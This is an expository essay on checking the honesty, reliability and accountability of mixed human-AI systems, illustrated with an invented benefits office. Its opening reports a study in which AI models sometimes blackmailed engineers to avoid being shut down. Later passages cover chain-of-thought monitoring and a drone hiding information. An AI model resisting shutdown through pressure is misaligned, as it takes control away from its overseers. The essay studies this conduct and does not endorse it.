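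Some of the most striking gaps between stated values and behaviour appeared in a 2025 study that placed models in fictional ethical dilemmas. Models from several developers sometimes acted very badly, for example by blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examined how training could prevent this. Its experiments on older Claude models compared training on cases like those in the test with training that focused more on the reasons for behaving well.

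Training a model on similar cases improved its score on that test but not its results in separate audits. Training a model to advise people about their ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero, although advising on a dilemma is quite different from facing one. Training on documents about the constitution and on stories of AI systems behaving well also helped.

This is better evidence than a model's own statement of its values. The researchers changed what the model had learned about good conduct, then saw its conduct change in situations unlike those in the training. The result suggests that explained values can influence actions, but it does not show that a value the model cites for a particular action influenced that action. A model could behave well out of something like habit and then cite whichever principle seemed to fit, much as Nisbett and Wilson think people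 do.

It is also unclear how well such training generalizes. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who found that one kind of training carried over and another did not. An office that buys a model with excellent scores on ethical dilemmas still has to find out how the model weighs speed against accuracy when it helps with benefit claims.

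### Is a reason that others can check enough?

An unfaithful explanation can still be useful if it lets someone check the answer, as the path through the maze does in Fok and Weld's example. If a program refuses a claim, citing a missing contribution that the claimant needed, and the record confirms that the contribution is missing, the refusal is right whatever caused the program to refuse.

This works because the rule requires a refusal. The guidance on undated letters only permits a hold, so checking the letter does not settle whether the office should hold the claim. The check also does not show that most claims from postcode Y go through with the same flaw.

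The claimant also needs a faithful reason to know what to do next. Someone from postcode X who reads that the letter has no date will probably go back to the ward for a new one. By the invented figures, a dated letter would lower the chance of a hold only from 80 to 78 per cent. The officer's check would have confirmed the stated reason, but the claimant would have wasted a journey to the hospital.

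Similarly, developers who believe the stated reason when they repair the system may improve how it reads dates and leave its response to postcodes unchanged.

Monitoring for misconduct doesn't require a complete explanation of the model's behaviour. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, monitoring a model's chain of thought can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. A single suspicious sentence may be enough to prompt a closer look. A chain of thought that mentions an influence in 88 per cent of cases is therefore valuable, provided nobody treats the lack of a mention in the other cases as proof that the model did nothing wrong.

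An office can therefore accept a stated reason if it has checked that reason and the reason settles the claim. When staff or programs have discretion, the office also needs to compare their decisions on pairs of files that differ only in the suspected influence. Officers should take this test too, since they may be no better than the stocking shoppers at noticing what sways them.

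## How can the three requirements be written as a specification and checked?

Nobody can check an office's promise that its staff and programs will communicate reliably until someone defines what would break it. A specification states the required behaviour precisely enough to test whether a system meets it, or to prove that it does. Writing one also reveals questions that ordinary wording leaves open, such as whether a confident guess counts as insincere.

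### Four candidate formulas

Van Leeuwen and colleagues stated their requirements in words. The formulas below only illustrate how one might write them in logic, and each leaves something out. In each formula, *i* is any agent (person or machine) and φ is any statement, such as "the husband is staying in hospital".

The first formula covers sincerity:

G (Saysᵢ φ → Bᵢ φ)

G means "at every moment", Saysᵢ φ means that the agent asserts φ, the arrow means "if … then", and Bᵢ φ means that the agent believes φ. In words, an agent believes whatever it asserts. This rules out bluffing as well as lying. The MASK test of honesty in effect used a weaker rule, which forbids only asserting φ while believing the opposite:

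G ¬(Saysᵢ φ ∧ Bᵢ ¬φ)

Here ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". Neither rule requires an agent to speak, so an officer who never mentions the deadline satisfies both.

Reliability needs a probability:

P(φ | Saysᵢ φ ∧ *c*) ≥ *r*

When the agent asserts φ under conditions *c*, φ must be true with a probability of at least *r*. This formula leaves out stated confidence, which calibration measures, and an agent can satisfy it while being unreliable on one kind of claim. Suppose a program is right about 96 per cent of 900 in-patient claims but only 40 per cent of 100 out-patient claims. Its overall accuracy is 90.4 per cent, so it meets a standard of 90 per cent. The office can prevent poor accuracy on out-patient claims from being missed by setting a standard for each kind of claim.

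The requirement to give reasons might become:

G (Bᵢ φ → ∃*A* (Canᵢ *A* ∧ *A* supports φ ∧ *A* ∈ *E*))

The formula requires that for each belief there is (∃) an argument *A* that the agent can produce, that supports the belief, and that belongs to *E*, the set of arguments that survive under Dung's method. But *E* depends on which objections people have raised, and a claimant who does not know the rules will raise few. An argument that the agent made up afterwards can also satisfy the formula, so it does not require the reason to be faithful.

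The last formula concerns values:

G (Doesᵢ *a* → ∀*b* ∈ Optionsᵢ: *V*(*a*) ≥ *V*(*b*))

One possible specification is that if the agent does *a*, then *a* serves the declared values at least as well as every (∀) other option *b*. This is stricter than the Groningen wording, which requires agents to explain their actions but not to choose the best one. It is also weaker in one respect, because an agent can pick the best action without being able to explain it. The specification accepts any declared value, however bad, and leaves open whether the best action is judged by the facts or by what the agent knows.

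### What an agent knows and what it ought to do

Logicians usually model knowledge with possible situations. Agent i knows φ, written Kᵢ φ, if φ is true in every situation that the agent cannot tell apart from the actual one. An officer without the ward's record cannot tell whether the husband is an in-patient or an out-patient, so even a correct guess would not be knowledge. Unlike a belief, knowledge in this sense cannot be false. Deontic logics add operators for what an agent ought to do, may do or must not do.

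Combining knowledge and obligation in a logic can give odd results. *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2019) discusses a puzzle by the philosopher John Horty about a hidden coin. The agent wins €10 for betting correctly on which side is up, nothing for betting wrongly, and €5 for not betting. Whichever side is up, some bet would win €10, so in a logic where obligations depend on the facts, the agent ought to gamble. The agent can know this without knowing which bet to make.

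Ramírez Abarca and Broersen therefore separate objective from subjective obligation. Subjectively, one action beats another only if it is at least as good in every situation the agent cannot rule out, and better in at least one. Neither bet beats a guaranteed €5 or is beaten by it, so the agent has no subjective duty to bet. If not betting also paid €10, it would beat both bets, and the agent ought not to bet.

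This comparison does not settle a harder puzzle that Cignarale (2026) uses in *From Actions to Obligations* to illustrate a different logic. Ten miners are all in shaft A or all in shaft B, and the rescuers do not know which. Flood water is rising, and the rescuers have enough sandbags to block only one shaft.

| Action | Saved if miners are in A | Saved if miners are in B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
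| Block A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Block B | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Block neither | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Blocking neither shaft is never the best action given the facts, and it does not beat the others in every situation. Cignarale's logic compares averages instead:

Eᵢ(α) = Σ *f*(*w*) ÷ *n*

Here α is an action, *f*(*w*) is the score of outcome *w*, and the sum covers the *n* outcomes the agent considers possible after α. The agent ought to perform α under condition φ, written Oᵢ(α | φ), if φ holds after α and no available alternative has a higher average. The rescuers therefore ought to block neither shaft. An office that has only ranked its values could not use this method, because averages need numerical scores.

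Cignarale's second example is closer to a hybrid system. Alice must choose between two drugs for a patient. The first almost always works, unless the patient has an allergy that makes it useless. The second works 40 per cent of the time either way. Alice does not know whether the patient has the allergy and treats the two possibilities as equally likely, so for her the first drug has about a 50 per cent chance of working. Given what she knows, she ought to choose the first. Her colleague Bethany knows that the patient has the allergy. If she told Alice, Alice ought to choose the second drug instead, so Bethany ought to tell her.

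This duty to inform covers what the sincerity formula leaves out. A program in the benefits office is in Bethany's position if it holds the ward's record while the officer guesses. The logic can derive such a duty from who knows what, without a separate rule for each piece of information.

The logic has limits, some of which Cignarale plans to address. It treats all possible outcomes as equally likely, although few patients have any given allergy, and it assumes that all agents score outcomes alike. One of its axioms also needs correcting. The axiom implies that if an agent can perform an action but has no duty to perform it with a given result, the agent has a duty to perform it with the opposite result. The rescuers can block shaft A but have no duty to do so with any result, so the axiom implies that they have a duty that Cignarale's own definition rules out. Adding the condition that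 no alternative has a higher average would fix the axiom. Anyone who builds such a logic into a program should first have a computer check the proofs.

### Searching a model of the office

A model checker takes a formula and a model of a system, and searches for a violation of the formula in all the states the model can reach. If it finds one, it returns the steps that led to it, known as a counterexample.

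Here is a small model of the benefits office. The claimant lives 30 miles from the hospital, so she qualifies only while her husband is staying there. The model tracks where he is, what the officer's screen shows, and whether the claim is open, paid or refused. While the claim is open, one of these steps happens at a time:

- If the screen is blank, the program reads the ward's record and displays "staying" or "out-patient".
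- The ward discharges the husband, who becomes an out-patient.
- The officer pays if the screen shows "staying" and refuses if it shows "out-patient".

The three facts allow 18 combinations, of which the model can reach eight. The office wants every payment to go to someone who qualifies:

AG (paid → staying)

A means "on every possible course of events", so AG covers every state the model can reach. The search finds a violation:

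| Step | Event | Husband | Screen | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The claim arrives | Staying | Blank | Open |
| 1 | The program reads the record | Staying | "Staying" | Open |
| 2 | The ward discharges the husband | Out-patient | "Staying" | Open |
| 3 | The officer pays | Out-patient | "Staying" | Paid |

If the program's latest reading counts as its belief, the program is sincere in all eight states. Its message was true when it appeared and became false at step 2.

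A stricter formula requires the officer to know that the payment is right:

AG (paid → K_officer staying)

This fails even when the husband is still in hospital. The officer would see the same screen if the ward had just discharged him, so the payment is correct only by luck.

Suppose the office changes the system so that a discharge clears the screen and makes the program read the record again. The model can now reach only six states, and both formulas hold in all of them. But this proof assumes that news of a discharge arrives instantly. If the officer can pay before it arrives, the violation can happen again.

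The office also wants to decide every claim eventually:

AG (open → AF (paid or refused))

AF means "at some point on every course of events". The formula holds here only because the model never allows everyone to be idle at once. If the officer could leave a claim untouched forever, the formula would fail. Model checkers let users exclude endless delay by adding a fairness condition, but that condition is an assumption about the officer that the office still has to justify.

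If the program is a language model whose behaviour nobody can reduce to a few rules, the office can model it as able to display either message, whatever the record contains. The original system fails this test. If the payment system rereads the ward's record before releasing money, the payment formula holds whatever the program displays. The program could still cause wrong refusals, because nothing rechecks refusals.

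### Drones and their commanders

*Engineering Responsible And Explainable Models In Human-Agent Collectives* (Abeywickrama et al., 2023) applies model checking to a much larger hybrid system. It uses MCMAS, a model checker for multi-agent systems that can also check formulas about knowledge. In the case study, two teams use drones to survey a disaster area. The model has 11 agents: three drones, three "bronze" commanders who watch the video and can take manual control, two "silver" commanders who assign tasks, two planning programs, and the environment. It describes people and machines in the same way, by their possible states, the actions available in each state, and the rules for moving between states.

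The researchers checked 31 formulas, including these requirements:

- If the weather makes flying risky, the drones stay on the ground.
- If a drone loses contact, the silver commander immediately tells the other drone in the team to stop.
- A bronze commander can take manual control only if the drone is not avoiding an emergency or low on battery.
- If a drone enters a no-fly zone, the silver commander hears of it immediately.

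The first becomes AG (risky → AX on ground), where AX means "in every possible next state". The model had about 7 × 10³⁸ reachable states, but the check took 9.5 seconds. A checker can handle this many states quickly by representing large sets of them compactly instead of visiting them one by one.

In one case about honest communication between machines, a drone might hide its route or availability from a drone in the other team to benefit its own commander. In the model, it must answer if the other drone is flying but need not answer if the other is on the ground. Abeywickrama and colleagues treat this as a question of control, but note that both of their ethical principles would have forbidden lying if they had modelled it as an ethical dilemma. How the engineer classifies the problem can therefore determine what the specification permits.

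The two ethical principles use scores for the consequences of each action. The utilitarian principle permits the action with the highest score. The do-no-harm principle permits only actions with a score of zero or more. In one dilemma, a drone is about to run out of battery over a full football stadium, and can either crash there or climb and hit a small passenger aircraft. If both outcomes score below zero, do-no-harm permits neither, even though the drone must do one or the other. The utilitarian principle gives an answer, but that answer depends on scores that an engineer chose using safety rules and codes of conduct. The checker can verify that the drone follows these scores, but it cannot verify that they are right.

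The researchers also use counterexamples as explanations. In another dilemma, a failing drone can hit either a hangar containing the team's own aircraft and equipment or a public car park. It must ask the silver commander for permission to hit the hangar. The checker found that a formula requiring this permission was violated, and the trace showed that the commander had refused, so an engineer can see why the drone may not choose the hangar. The commander is free to refuse, so the violation does not necessarily mean that something went wrong. The trace shows how the formula failed, but someone still has to judge whether the fault lies with the drone, the commander or the formula. The specification also sets out who has authority without checking how well they use it, so a commander can protect the team's equipment at the expense of the cars.

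For ethical dilemmas, the engineer can step through a simulation that lists which actions are permitted and forbidden, the reasons, and the principle applied. Some of the formulas check that each evaluation of the consequences leads to the matching explanation, so the explanations are faithful within the model. A real drone's explanations would be faithful only if its software worked like the model.

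A proof applies to the formula, which may differ from its description in words. Abeywickrama and colleagues say one formula means that when a drone is avoiding an emergency, the bronze commander knows that manual control is unavailable. The printed formula instead requires that a commander who requests manual control knows it is allowed. A commander who never makes a request would satisfy the formula without knowing anything about the emergency.

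The researchers acknowledge several other limits. They had to know all the actions and consequences in advance, and MCMAS cannot verify machine-learning models. Its modelling language assumes that all agents can see one another's actions instantly, and the same kind of assumption made the repaired benefits office look safe. The engineer who builds the model also judges whether it resolves the dilemmas, and no users have tested the explanations.

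### Modelling the person

The model of the benefits office assumes that the officer always reads the screen and acts on it. If the officer can also pay without looking, the repaired system fails in two steps. The ward discharges the husband, and the officer then pays while the screen is still blank. Modellers have to allow the officer some freedom, but not unlimited freedom, because almost every formula fails if the officer might do anything, and a proof that assumes perfect obedience reveals little about a real officer.

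Wang and Pinto (2023), in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, explain why people are the hardest part to model. Engineers can model a machine because they are designing it, and they can use what they know of the field to model its surroundings. A person's performance depends on workload, trust, boredom and other states that are hard to define and measure. Wang and Pinto concentrate on aviation and describe several kinds of formal model:

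- Task models divide an activity into smaller and smaller actions. Researchers can add typical human errors and check whether any of them leads to danger.
- Cognitive models represent the thinking behind the actions. They can capture why a person makes an error, but their complexity makes them harder to check.
- Models of mode confusion compare the machine's actual state with the state its operator thinks it is in.
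- Knowledge models represent what the operator knows or believes. One of them, applied to the crash of Air France flight 447, reproduced an investigation's conclusion that the pilots no longer believed any of their displays.

Wang and Pinto found that few formal models handle uncertainty and that researchers have paid little attention to workload. These gaps matter because people's error rates vary. In studies that Wang and Pinto cite, operators missed more of an automated system's failures when the system was more reliable. If the office measures how often officers catch the program's errors and then installs a better program, the measured rate may be too high for the new one.

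Knowledge models have a further problem, called logical omniscience. In the standard logic, an agent knows everything that follows from what it knows, so a chess player would know the result of a game after the first move. Moses and Shamo (2013), in *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems*, propose a more modest model of what an operator knows, built in three steps:

1. The operator knows what the display shows.
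2. The operator draws immediate conclusions, such as which of two numbers is larger.
3. The operator applies a fixed set of learned rules once, and does not reason further from the results.

A display can therefore contain all the necessary facts and still require too many inferences from its user. Suppose the officer's screen shows when the program read the ward's record, and another window lists discharges. The officer has to infer first that the record is out of date, and then that the claimant no longer qualifies. If each inference uses a separate learned rule, an operator in this model never reaches the second conclusion.

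Moses and Shamo set two standards for an operator's knowledge. It is sound if everything the operator thinks they know is true. It is adequate if it is sound and the operator recognises every unacceptable state of the system. They prove that when this knowledge is sound, the operator knows only what an ideal reasoner with the same display would also know. So if an acceptable state and an unacceptable one look identical on the display, better training cannot make the operator's knowledge adequate, and the designers have to change the system.

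Moses and Shamo illustrate this with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that massively overdosed six people between June 1985 and January 1987. In two of the accidents, the operator edited the treatment data so quickly that the machine did not register the change. The screen showed the new values and indicated that the machine was ready, but the machine treated the patient using the old ones. The operator would have seen the same screen if the machine had accepted the edit. They show that an indicator of whether the machine has processed the new data would make the operator's knowledge satisfactory.

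The officer in the unrepaired benefits office has the same problem, because the screen shows "staying" both before and after a discharge. Moses and Shamo knew about the Therac-25's fault before they built their model, so the example does not show that designers would find such faults in advance. They also assume that the operator notices and understands the display and draws conclusions instantly, so their method can prove that a display gives too little information but not that a tired officer will use the information on a better one.

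### Monitoring an opaque system

An office rarely has a usable model of a program it has bought, but it can still see the program's inputs and outputs. *Bayesian Network Conflict Detection for Normative Monitoring of Black-Box Systems* (Onnes, Dastani and Renooij, 2023) proposes comparing each input and output with a second, transparent model of what is acceptable in the current context. In the paper's example, a medical program that several hospitals use may be accurate in general but give advice that conflicts with one hospital's protocols or with additional facts about a patient.

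The second model is a Bayesian network, a diagram that shows how variables depend on one another and with what probabilities. Given the values of some variables, it can calculate the probabilities of the others. Experts can build such a network by hand and inspect it.

To detect conflicts, they adapt a measure from Jensen, Chamberlain and colleagues (1990), in *Analysis in HUGIN of Data Conflict*. The original measure compares how probable a set of observations would be if they were unrelated with how probable they are together. Onnes and colleagues remove any conflict among the inputs, since an unusual patient is not the program's fault. This leaves:

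IOconfl = log [P(*o*) × P(*i*) ÷ P(*o* and *i*)] = log [P(*o*) ÷ P(*o* | *i*)]

Here *o* is the program's output, *i* is its inputs, and P is the network's probability in the current context. The result is positive if the inputs make the output less probable.

The obvious rule is to flag every positive result. In a follow-up, *Normative Monitoring Using Bayesian Networks* (2023), the same researchers argue that this flags the wrong cases, and propose a threshold that changes with the context:

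flag if IOconfl > log (*r* × P(*o*))

where *r* is the number of possible outputs. These invented examples from the benefits office have two possible outputs, pay and hold:

| Output | Probability before inputs | Probability after inputs | Ratio | Flag if above zero | Flag with new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 80% | 60% | 1.33 | Yes | No |
| Hold | 30% | 45% | 0.67 | No | Yes |

The new threshold is more sensible in both cases. Paying has become less probable and holding more probable, but paying is still favoured and holding is not.

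P(*o*) appears on both sides of the new rule and cancels out, so the monitor flags an output whenever P(*o* | *i*) is below 1 ÷ *r*. The conflict measure no longer affects the result, which depends only on whether the network gives the output less than an equal share of the probability. With six possible outputs, an equal share is about 17 per cent, so the monitor could pass an output with a probability of 20 per cent even if another had 70 per cent.

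Onnes and colleagues tried three methods on an existing network that diagnoses heart disease in newborns from information given over the telephone. Experts at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London had helped to build the network. To simulate the AI system, they removed the contextual facts from the same network, so that it diagnosed from four reported findings. They then paired each of the 40 combinations of findings, and the resulting diagnosis, with six contexts that differed in the baby's age and whether it had lacked oxygen at birth.

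Of these 240 cases, the original conflict measure flagged 28, the adapted measure with a threshold of zero flagged 12, and the adapted measure with the new threshold flagged five. In total, 38 cases were flagged by at least one method, but only one was flagged by all three.

The choice of method therefore makes a large difference, but these counts do not show which method is best, because they do not show which outputs were really unacceptable. The experiment also used a network of disease probabilities, whereas Onnes and colleagues stress in the workshop paper that their approach needs a model of what people should accept, which may differ from what usually happens. If an office built its network from past decisions, the monitor could flag a fair decision because the office used to decide such claims unfairly.

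Since the monitor needs only inputs and outputs, an office could also use it to check officers' decisions. It would still miss anything the office does not record, such as what an officer told a claimant at the counter. Monitors can sometimes infer unobserved actions, and in experiments reported in *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015), those that did so detected more violations than traditional monitors. But a letter that correctly refuses a claim reveals little about whether the officer explained the refusal well.

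### What each kind of check can establish

| Method | What it examines | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | All states of a model | The model never breaks the formula | Whether the model and formula match what matters in practice |
| Testing | Selected cases, run on the real system | Particular faults, and error rates for similar cases | Other kinds of case, and later changes |
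| Monitoring | Cases in real use | A violation, or a reason to suspect one | Events it cannot observe, and future cases |
| User studies | People using the system | Whether people understand and use what it tells them | Whether what it tells them is true or faithful |

Proof works well for rules about who may do what and when, such as the rule that nobody releases money before the payment system has reread the record. It can cover rare sequences of events that testers would not think of, such as the discharge that happens between the program's message and the payment.

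Testing suits the reliability formula because it measures the real program and the real officer. If a team decides 300 randomly chosen claims without an error, the office can be 95 per cent confident that the team's error rate on such claims is below about 1 per cent. This does not apply to claims of a kind missing from the sample. Rationale test sets concentrate on rare cases, so they are good at finding faults, but their scores do not estimate everyday error rates. The candidate formulas do not cover whether stated reasons and values are faithful. Tests that change a suspected influence are also the best check on that.

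Monitoring can find problems that appear only in use, for instance after a supplier changes the program. One payment to an out-patient's wife who lives 30 miles away shows that the office has broken its payment rule, but no number of correct payments proves that it never will. A monitor cannot detect a breach of a promise to decide every claim "eventually", because an open claim might still be decided tomorrow. The office should therefore promise a decision within a fixed time.

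Utrecht University's project on hybrid systems aims for checks that also show how far a system meets its principles. A model checker can show that a formula fails, but not whether the failure would happen once a day or once a century. The benefits office can combine methods by using a counterexample to design a test and then measuring how often the problem occurs. For example, it could compare the times of discharges and payments in last year's records.

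User studies are necessary because an argument can be acceptable under a formula even when the claimant cannot follow it. For example, a letter might satisfy the formula for giving reasons by correctly stating that the claim fails "under the distance condition for out-patients". To check whether claimants understand the letter, the office could ask a group of them what they would need to change to qualify.

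## Who answers for a hybrid system, and what does the law require to be explained?

When a hybrid system wrongly refuses a claim, the claimant may want someone to correct the decision, explain it, apologise and pay for the harm. An officer can correct, explain and apologise, and the office can pay. A program can perhaps correct and explain the decision, but few people would accept its apology. Philosophers disagree about whether this limits only whom we can blame, or also how far we can treat a program's messages as reasons for belief.

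### The testimony gap

Most writers on the ethics of AI think that machines cannot be morally responsible for what they do. Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that this has a neglected consequence. Their argument builds on the work of the philosopher Robert Brandom:

1. To assert something is to act. The speaker becomes committed to defending the claim with reasons and to accepting what follows from it. Anyone who says that an object is pure copper must also accept that it conducts electricity, and deny that it is aluminium.
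2. Only an agent that others can hold responsible can take on such a commitment.
3. Nobody can hold a machine responsible.
4. So a machine cannot assert anything, and its output is not testimony.

A machine's output gives people a reason to believe it only if a person vouches for the machine by taking responsibility for the quality of that output.

Brandom illustrates the first premise with a two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire. The child does not grab a favourite toy and run, and so does not really understand the words. For the third premise, Sparrow and Flenady argue that a responsible agent must be capable of remorse and a fitting object of punishment. They say we recognise remorse in faces, voices and bodies, and a machine has no body that would let us tell real remorse from pretence. They accept that this is controversial, but they need only the conclusion that machines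 are not responsible, whatever the explanation.

Another of Brandom's examples is a parrot that reliably squawks "That is red!" at red things. A listener can infer that something red is nearby, as they could from a light sensor, but the parrot has not claimed anything.

The parrot also shows that the conclusion is weaker than it sounds. If the bird is right 99 times in 100, its squawk is good evidence for anyone who knows its record. Sparrow and Flenady accept that people can form beliefs this way, but insist that the person who draws the inference is responsible for it. A program's output can therefore be strong evidence, but it has no author who must answer for it if it is false.

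This matters when someone disputes a decision. An officer who defends a refusal by saying "the computer said so" is offering an excuse. To justify the refusal, the officer would have to give grounds for it, or for trusting the program on claims of this kind.

According to Sparrow and Flenady, a person can vouch for a machine without understanding all its workings. Long observation may be enough, if others recognise the observer's judgement as sound. The wider community decides who may vouch for what, and can revise that decision, much as later judges can depart from a precedent. But it would be unjust to make people answer for output they had no means of checking, as when an officer has to sign a recommendation every two minutes.

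One supporting point is now dated. In a footnote, they remark that ChatGPT can state that a red thing is not green but cannot stop at a red light. Driverless cars do stop at red lights, and many language models now act as agents, so machines increasingly do what their output implies. This weakens the comparison with the two-year-old but does not affect the premise about responsibility.

### Do machines follow reasons?

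In *Digital Humanism and the Limits of AI*, Nida-Rümelin argues that computers simulate thinking but do not think. The argument relies on John Searle's thought experiment about a person who knows no Chinese and sits in a room following English instructions for matching Chinese symbols. The person's answers look like a native speaker's, but the person understands none of them. Likewise, a computer has no intentions or expectations, and its physical states mean something only because people interpret them. Nida-Rümelin concludes that people cannot pass their responsibility on to autonomous systems, and that they become responsible for more as technology extends what they can do.

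According to Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, most philosophers in the debate hold that AI systems cannot bear responsibility because they lack freedom and cannot act for reasons. On this view, a missing contribution may cause a program to refuse a claim, but the program does not treat it as a reason for refusing.

Nida-Rümelin also appeals to Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that mathematical proof is largely beyond what algorithms can do. This part of the argument is unconvincing, because a program can find proofs even though no algorithm can settle every mathematical question. AI systems have now proved conjectures that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades.

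Searle's argument does not depend on any of this. No test of behaviour can refute it, because the room in his thought experiment gives all the right answers. Varying the contributions can show whether they influenced the program's decision, but not whether the program understood why contributions matter.

### Machines that give an account of themselves

Langley defines three relevant abilities without mentioning blame. A system has explainable agency if it can give the reasons for its activities on request, and normative agency if it follows the norms of its society as far as possible. It has justified agency if it follows those norms and explains its activities in terms of them. Langley hypothesises that a system with the first two abilities needs no further mechanism for the third. To test this, researchers would build the first two separately, combine them, and see whether the combined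 system can justify its conduct.

The design requires the system to record, while it decides, the options it considers and why it prefers one. Later, the system has to find the relevant part of that record and explain it in terms the questioner understands. It does not have to feel remorse. A program that composes its explanation only when someone asks does not meet the first requirement.

Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, want software to take part in accountability, both by giving accounts and by demanding them. They had to choose among many definitions, since one review of 217 articles on non-governmental organisations found 113 conceptions of accountability. They draw on a common division of the process into three phases. If a claimant's money arrives a week late, the phases might run as follows:

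1. **Information.** The program reports that it held the claim because the ward's record was missing.
2. **Debate.** The officer asks why it did not request the record again. The program answers that its settings allow one request per claim.
3. **Judgment.** The officer decides whether this is an adequate defence and what should happen next.

Besides punishment, the reviewed literature lists correcting the error, paying compensation and preventing a repetition as possible outcomes. Here the office might refund a fare the claimant borrowed money to pay and raise the limit on requests. As a sanction, it could stop the program from holding claims without approval. The program can also ask an officer to account for overruling it, which suits a standard that applies to both people and machines.

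Cranefield and Oren argue that accountability gives control over agents and helps a system improve, and that software can serve both purposes. They expect a rational program to put more effort into tasks it may have to account for, which assumes that the program has goals a sanction would set back. A program might also learn to give accounts that satisfy the questioner. The research they cite distinguishes financial accounts, which an auditor checks against clear standards, from political accounts, which have to persuade an audience. An office should insist on financial accounts from its programs.

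Expecting to be called to account can also make people overcautious. Cranefield and Oren think rational software designed to reason about accountability should avoid this problem, but a program that loses powers after each wrong payment could reasonably respond by holding every doubtful claim.

Sparrow and Flenady could accept this procedure as good engineering, but they would add that the program's account becomes a justification only when a person is prepared to vouch for it. If nobody in the office can check the account, the debate has only added to the output that someone has to vouch for.

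### Requirements without blame

Even if machines cannot be responsible, the office can still require a program to be accurate and to output reasons and values that people can test. Similarly, building rules can require a beam to carry a certain load, although nobody would blame the beam for breaking.

Some of the wording would no longer be literally true. If a program cannot assert anything, it cannot lie. But honesty tests could still be used to find answers that change under pressure, and the office would have good reason to want that fixed.

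Buddeberg presents a harder challenge, because on her account being responsible includes giving reasons when the people an action affects ask legitimate questions. A program could produce the right sentences without being answerable to anyone, so a person has to answer. To do this, Buddeberg says, a human overseer would need recommendations they can understand, enough familiarity with the system, the ability to weigh the moral and legal aspects of each decision, and freedom from time pressure. If nobody understands how the system reached a conclusion, the overseer can explain why the office uses the system but cannot justify the result.

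The three requirements therefore still hold as specifications for machines, but they need an added statement of who vouches for what. The supplier could answer for the program's tested accuracy, the head of the office for using it on these claims, and the officer for the decision in the letter.

### Responsibility that belongs to a group

Dividing responsibility like this may misdescribe how good teams work. Palermos (2022), in *Responsibility in epistemic collaborations*, argues that some groups are responsible, as groups, for what they come to believe. The examples are groups of people, such as scientific research teams. Members who continually respond to one another find, by trial and error, a way of working that reliably produces true beliefs. They also notice each other's mistakes. For example, if an experimenter delivers data with weak peaks, the mathematician will notice and alert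 the physicist. Palermos attributes this reliability and care to the whole group because they come from the members' interaction.

A member who introduces a false belief may be responsible for part of the failure, but never for all of it. Palermos then doubts whether the individual is responsible even for that part. Members might instead be responsible, structurally and perhaps morally or legally, for breaking the joint commitments that the group's work depends on.

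A benefits office in which the program recommends and the officer signs would not qualify under Palermos's theory, because the influence runs only one way. An office in which each questions the other would come closer. But Palermos also lets a group count as responsible by default if no member expresses doubts about how the work is going. This is sensible for physicists who would recognise a bad reading, but it would be dangerous in a benefits office, where an officer might express no doubts because they have stopped checking.

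In *Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility*, Kropp and Renner (2026) extend the idea of joint responsibility to machines. Their case, condensed from clinical observations, concerns Noah, a boy who washes his hands compulsively. He is offered a wristband that measures signs of stress and prompts him to use techniques from his therapy. His therapists depend on his parents, on technicians, and on sensor data whose processing they only partly understand. Kropp and Renner conclude that responsibility arises in the relations between all of these and cannot be assigned to separate actors.

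This describes the treatment well as a set of relations, but Noah's father needs a person he can complain to. Kropp and Renner themselves ask whom people can turn to when they need an exception. One named person can be given the job of answering for an outcome even when many people and machines contributed to it.

### When either of two agents could have prevented the harm

Yazdanpanah, Gerding and colleagues (2022), in *Reasoning About Responsibility in Autonomous Systems*, call for formal methods that assign responsibility to individual members of such teams. They describe two approaches. Causal theories trace how particular events contributed to an outcome that has already happened. Strategic theories can also be applied in advance, because they identify which agents have the power to avoid an outcome.

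In an invented case, the two agents are a program and an officer. The ward discharges a claimant's husband on Monday, so she no longer qualifies. Before the office pays her on Tuesday, the program could reread the ward's record and the officer could telephone the ward, but neither does. The office pays her and reclaims the money after she has spent it.

| | Officer telephones | Officer does not telephone |
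|---|---|---|
| Program rereads the record | No wrong payment | No wrong payment |
| Program does not reread it | No wrong payment | Wrong payment |

The simplest causal test is whether the harm would still have happened if one agent had acted differently. It would not have happened if either the program or the officer had acted differently, so both caused it. A strategic theory gives the same result, since each could have prevented the payment whatever the other did.

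The two approaches give different answers to an old puzzle that Yazdanpanah and colleagues discuss. One enemy poisons a traveller's water canteen, another empties it, and the traveller dies of thirst in the desert. If only one enemy had held back, the traveller would still have died, so by the simple test neither caused the death, although the two together plainly did. Philosophers call this a responsibility void. In strategic terms, neither enemy alone could have saved the traveller, but the pair could have.

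Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern, whose causal theory Yazdanpanah and colleagues draw on, proposed a measure that covers both cases:

degree of responsibility = 1 ÷ (1 + *k*)

Here *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on this agent. The wrong payment already depends on each agent, so *k* is 0 and both have a degree of 1. In the desert, if we record only whether the traveller dies, the other enemy would first have to hold back, so *k* is 1 and each enemy has a degree of ½. The degrees for the wrong payment add up to 2, so a court could not use them as shares of the bill.

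Blame also depends on knowledge. A child who fires a pistol without knowing what it can do may cause a death without deserving blame. If the officer's screen showed "staying" with no date, the officer could have telephoned but had no particular reason to.

Responsibility also depends on the available options. Philosophers often excuse someone who had no alternative, but it is less clear whether to excuse someone whose only alternative was to break another rule. Suppose a manager had set a target that left no time for telephone calls. The officer could then have avoided the wrong payment only by missing the target. Yazdanpanah and colleagues regard such conflicts as an open problem and propose ranking the norms involved. In this case, the manager who set the target is more responsible than the officer. So is whoever decided that the program need not reread the record, since the program cannot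 be held responsible.

When applied in advance, the theory supports designs like this one, in which either of two agents can prevent a failure. The duplication requires extra resources, but it means that a single lapse does no harm. This protection disappears if each agent relies on the other, and operators do miss more errors when a machine is usually right.

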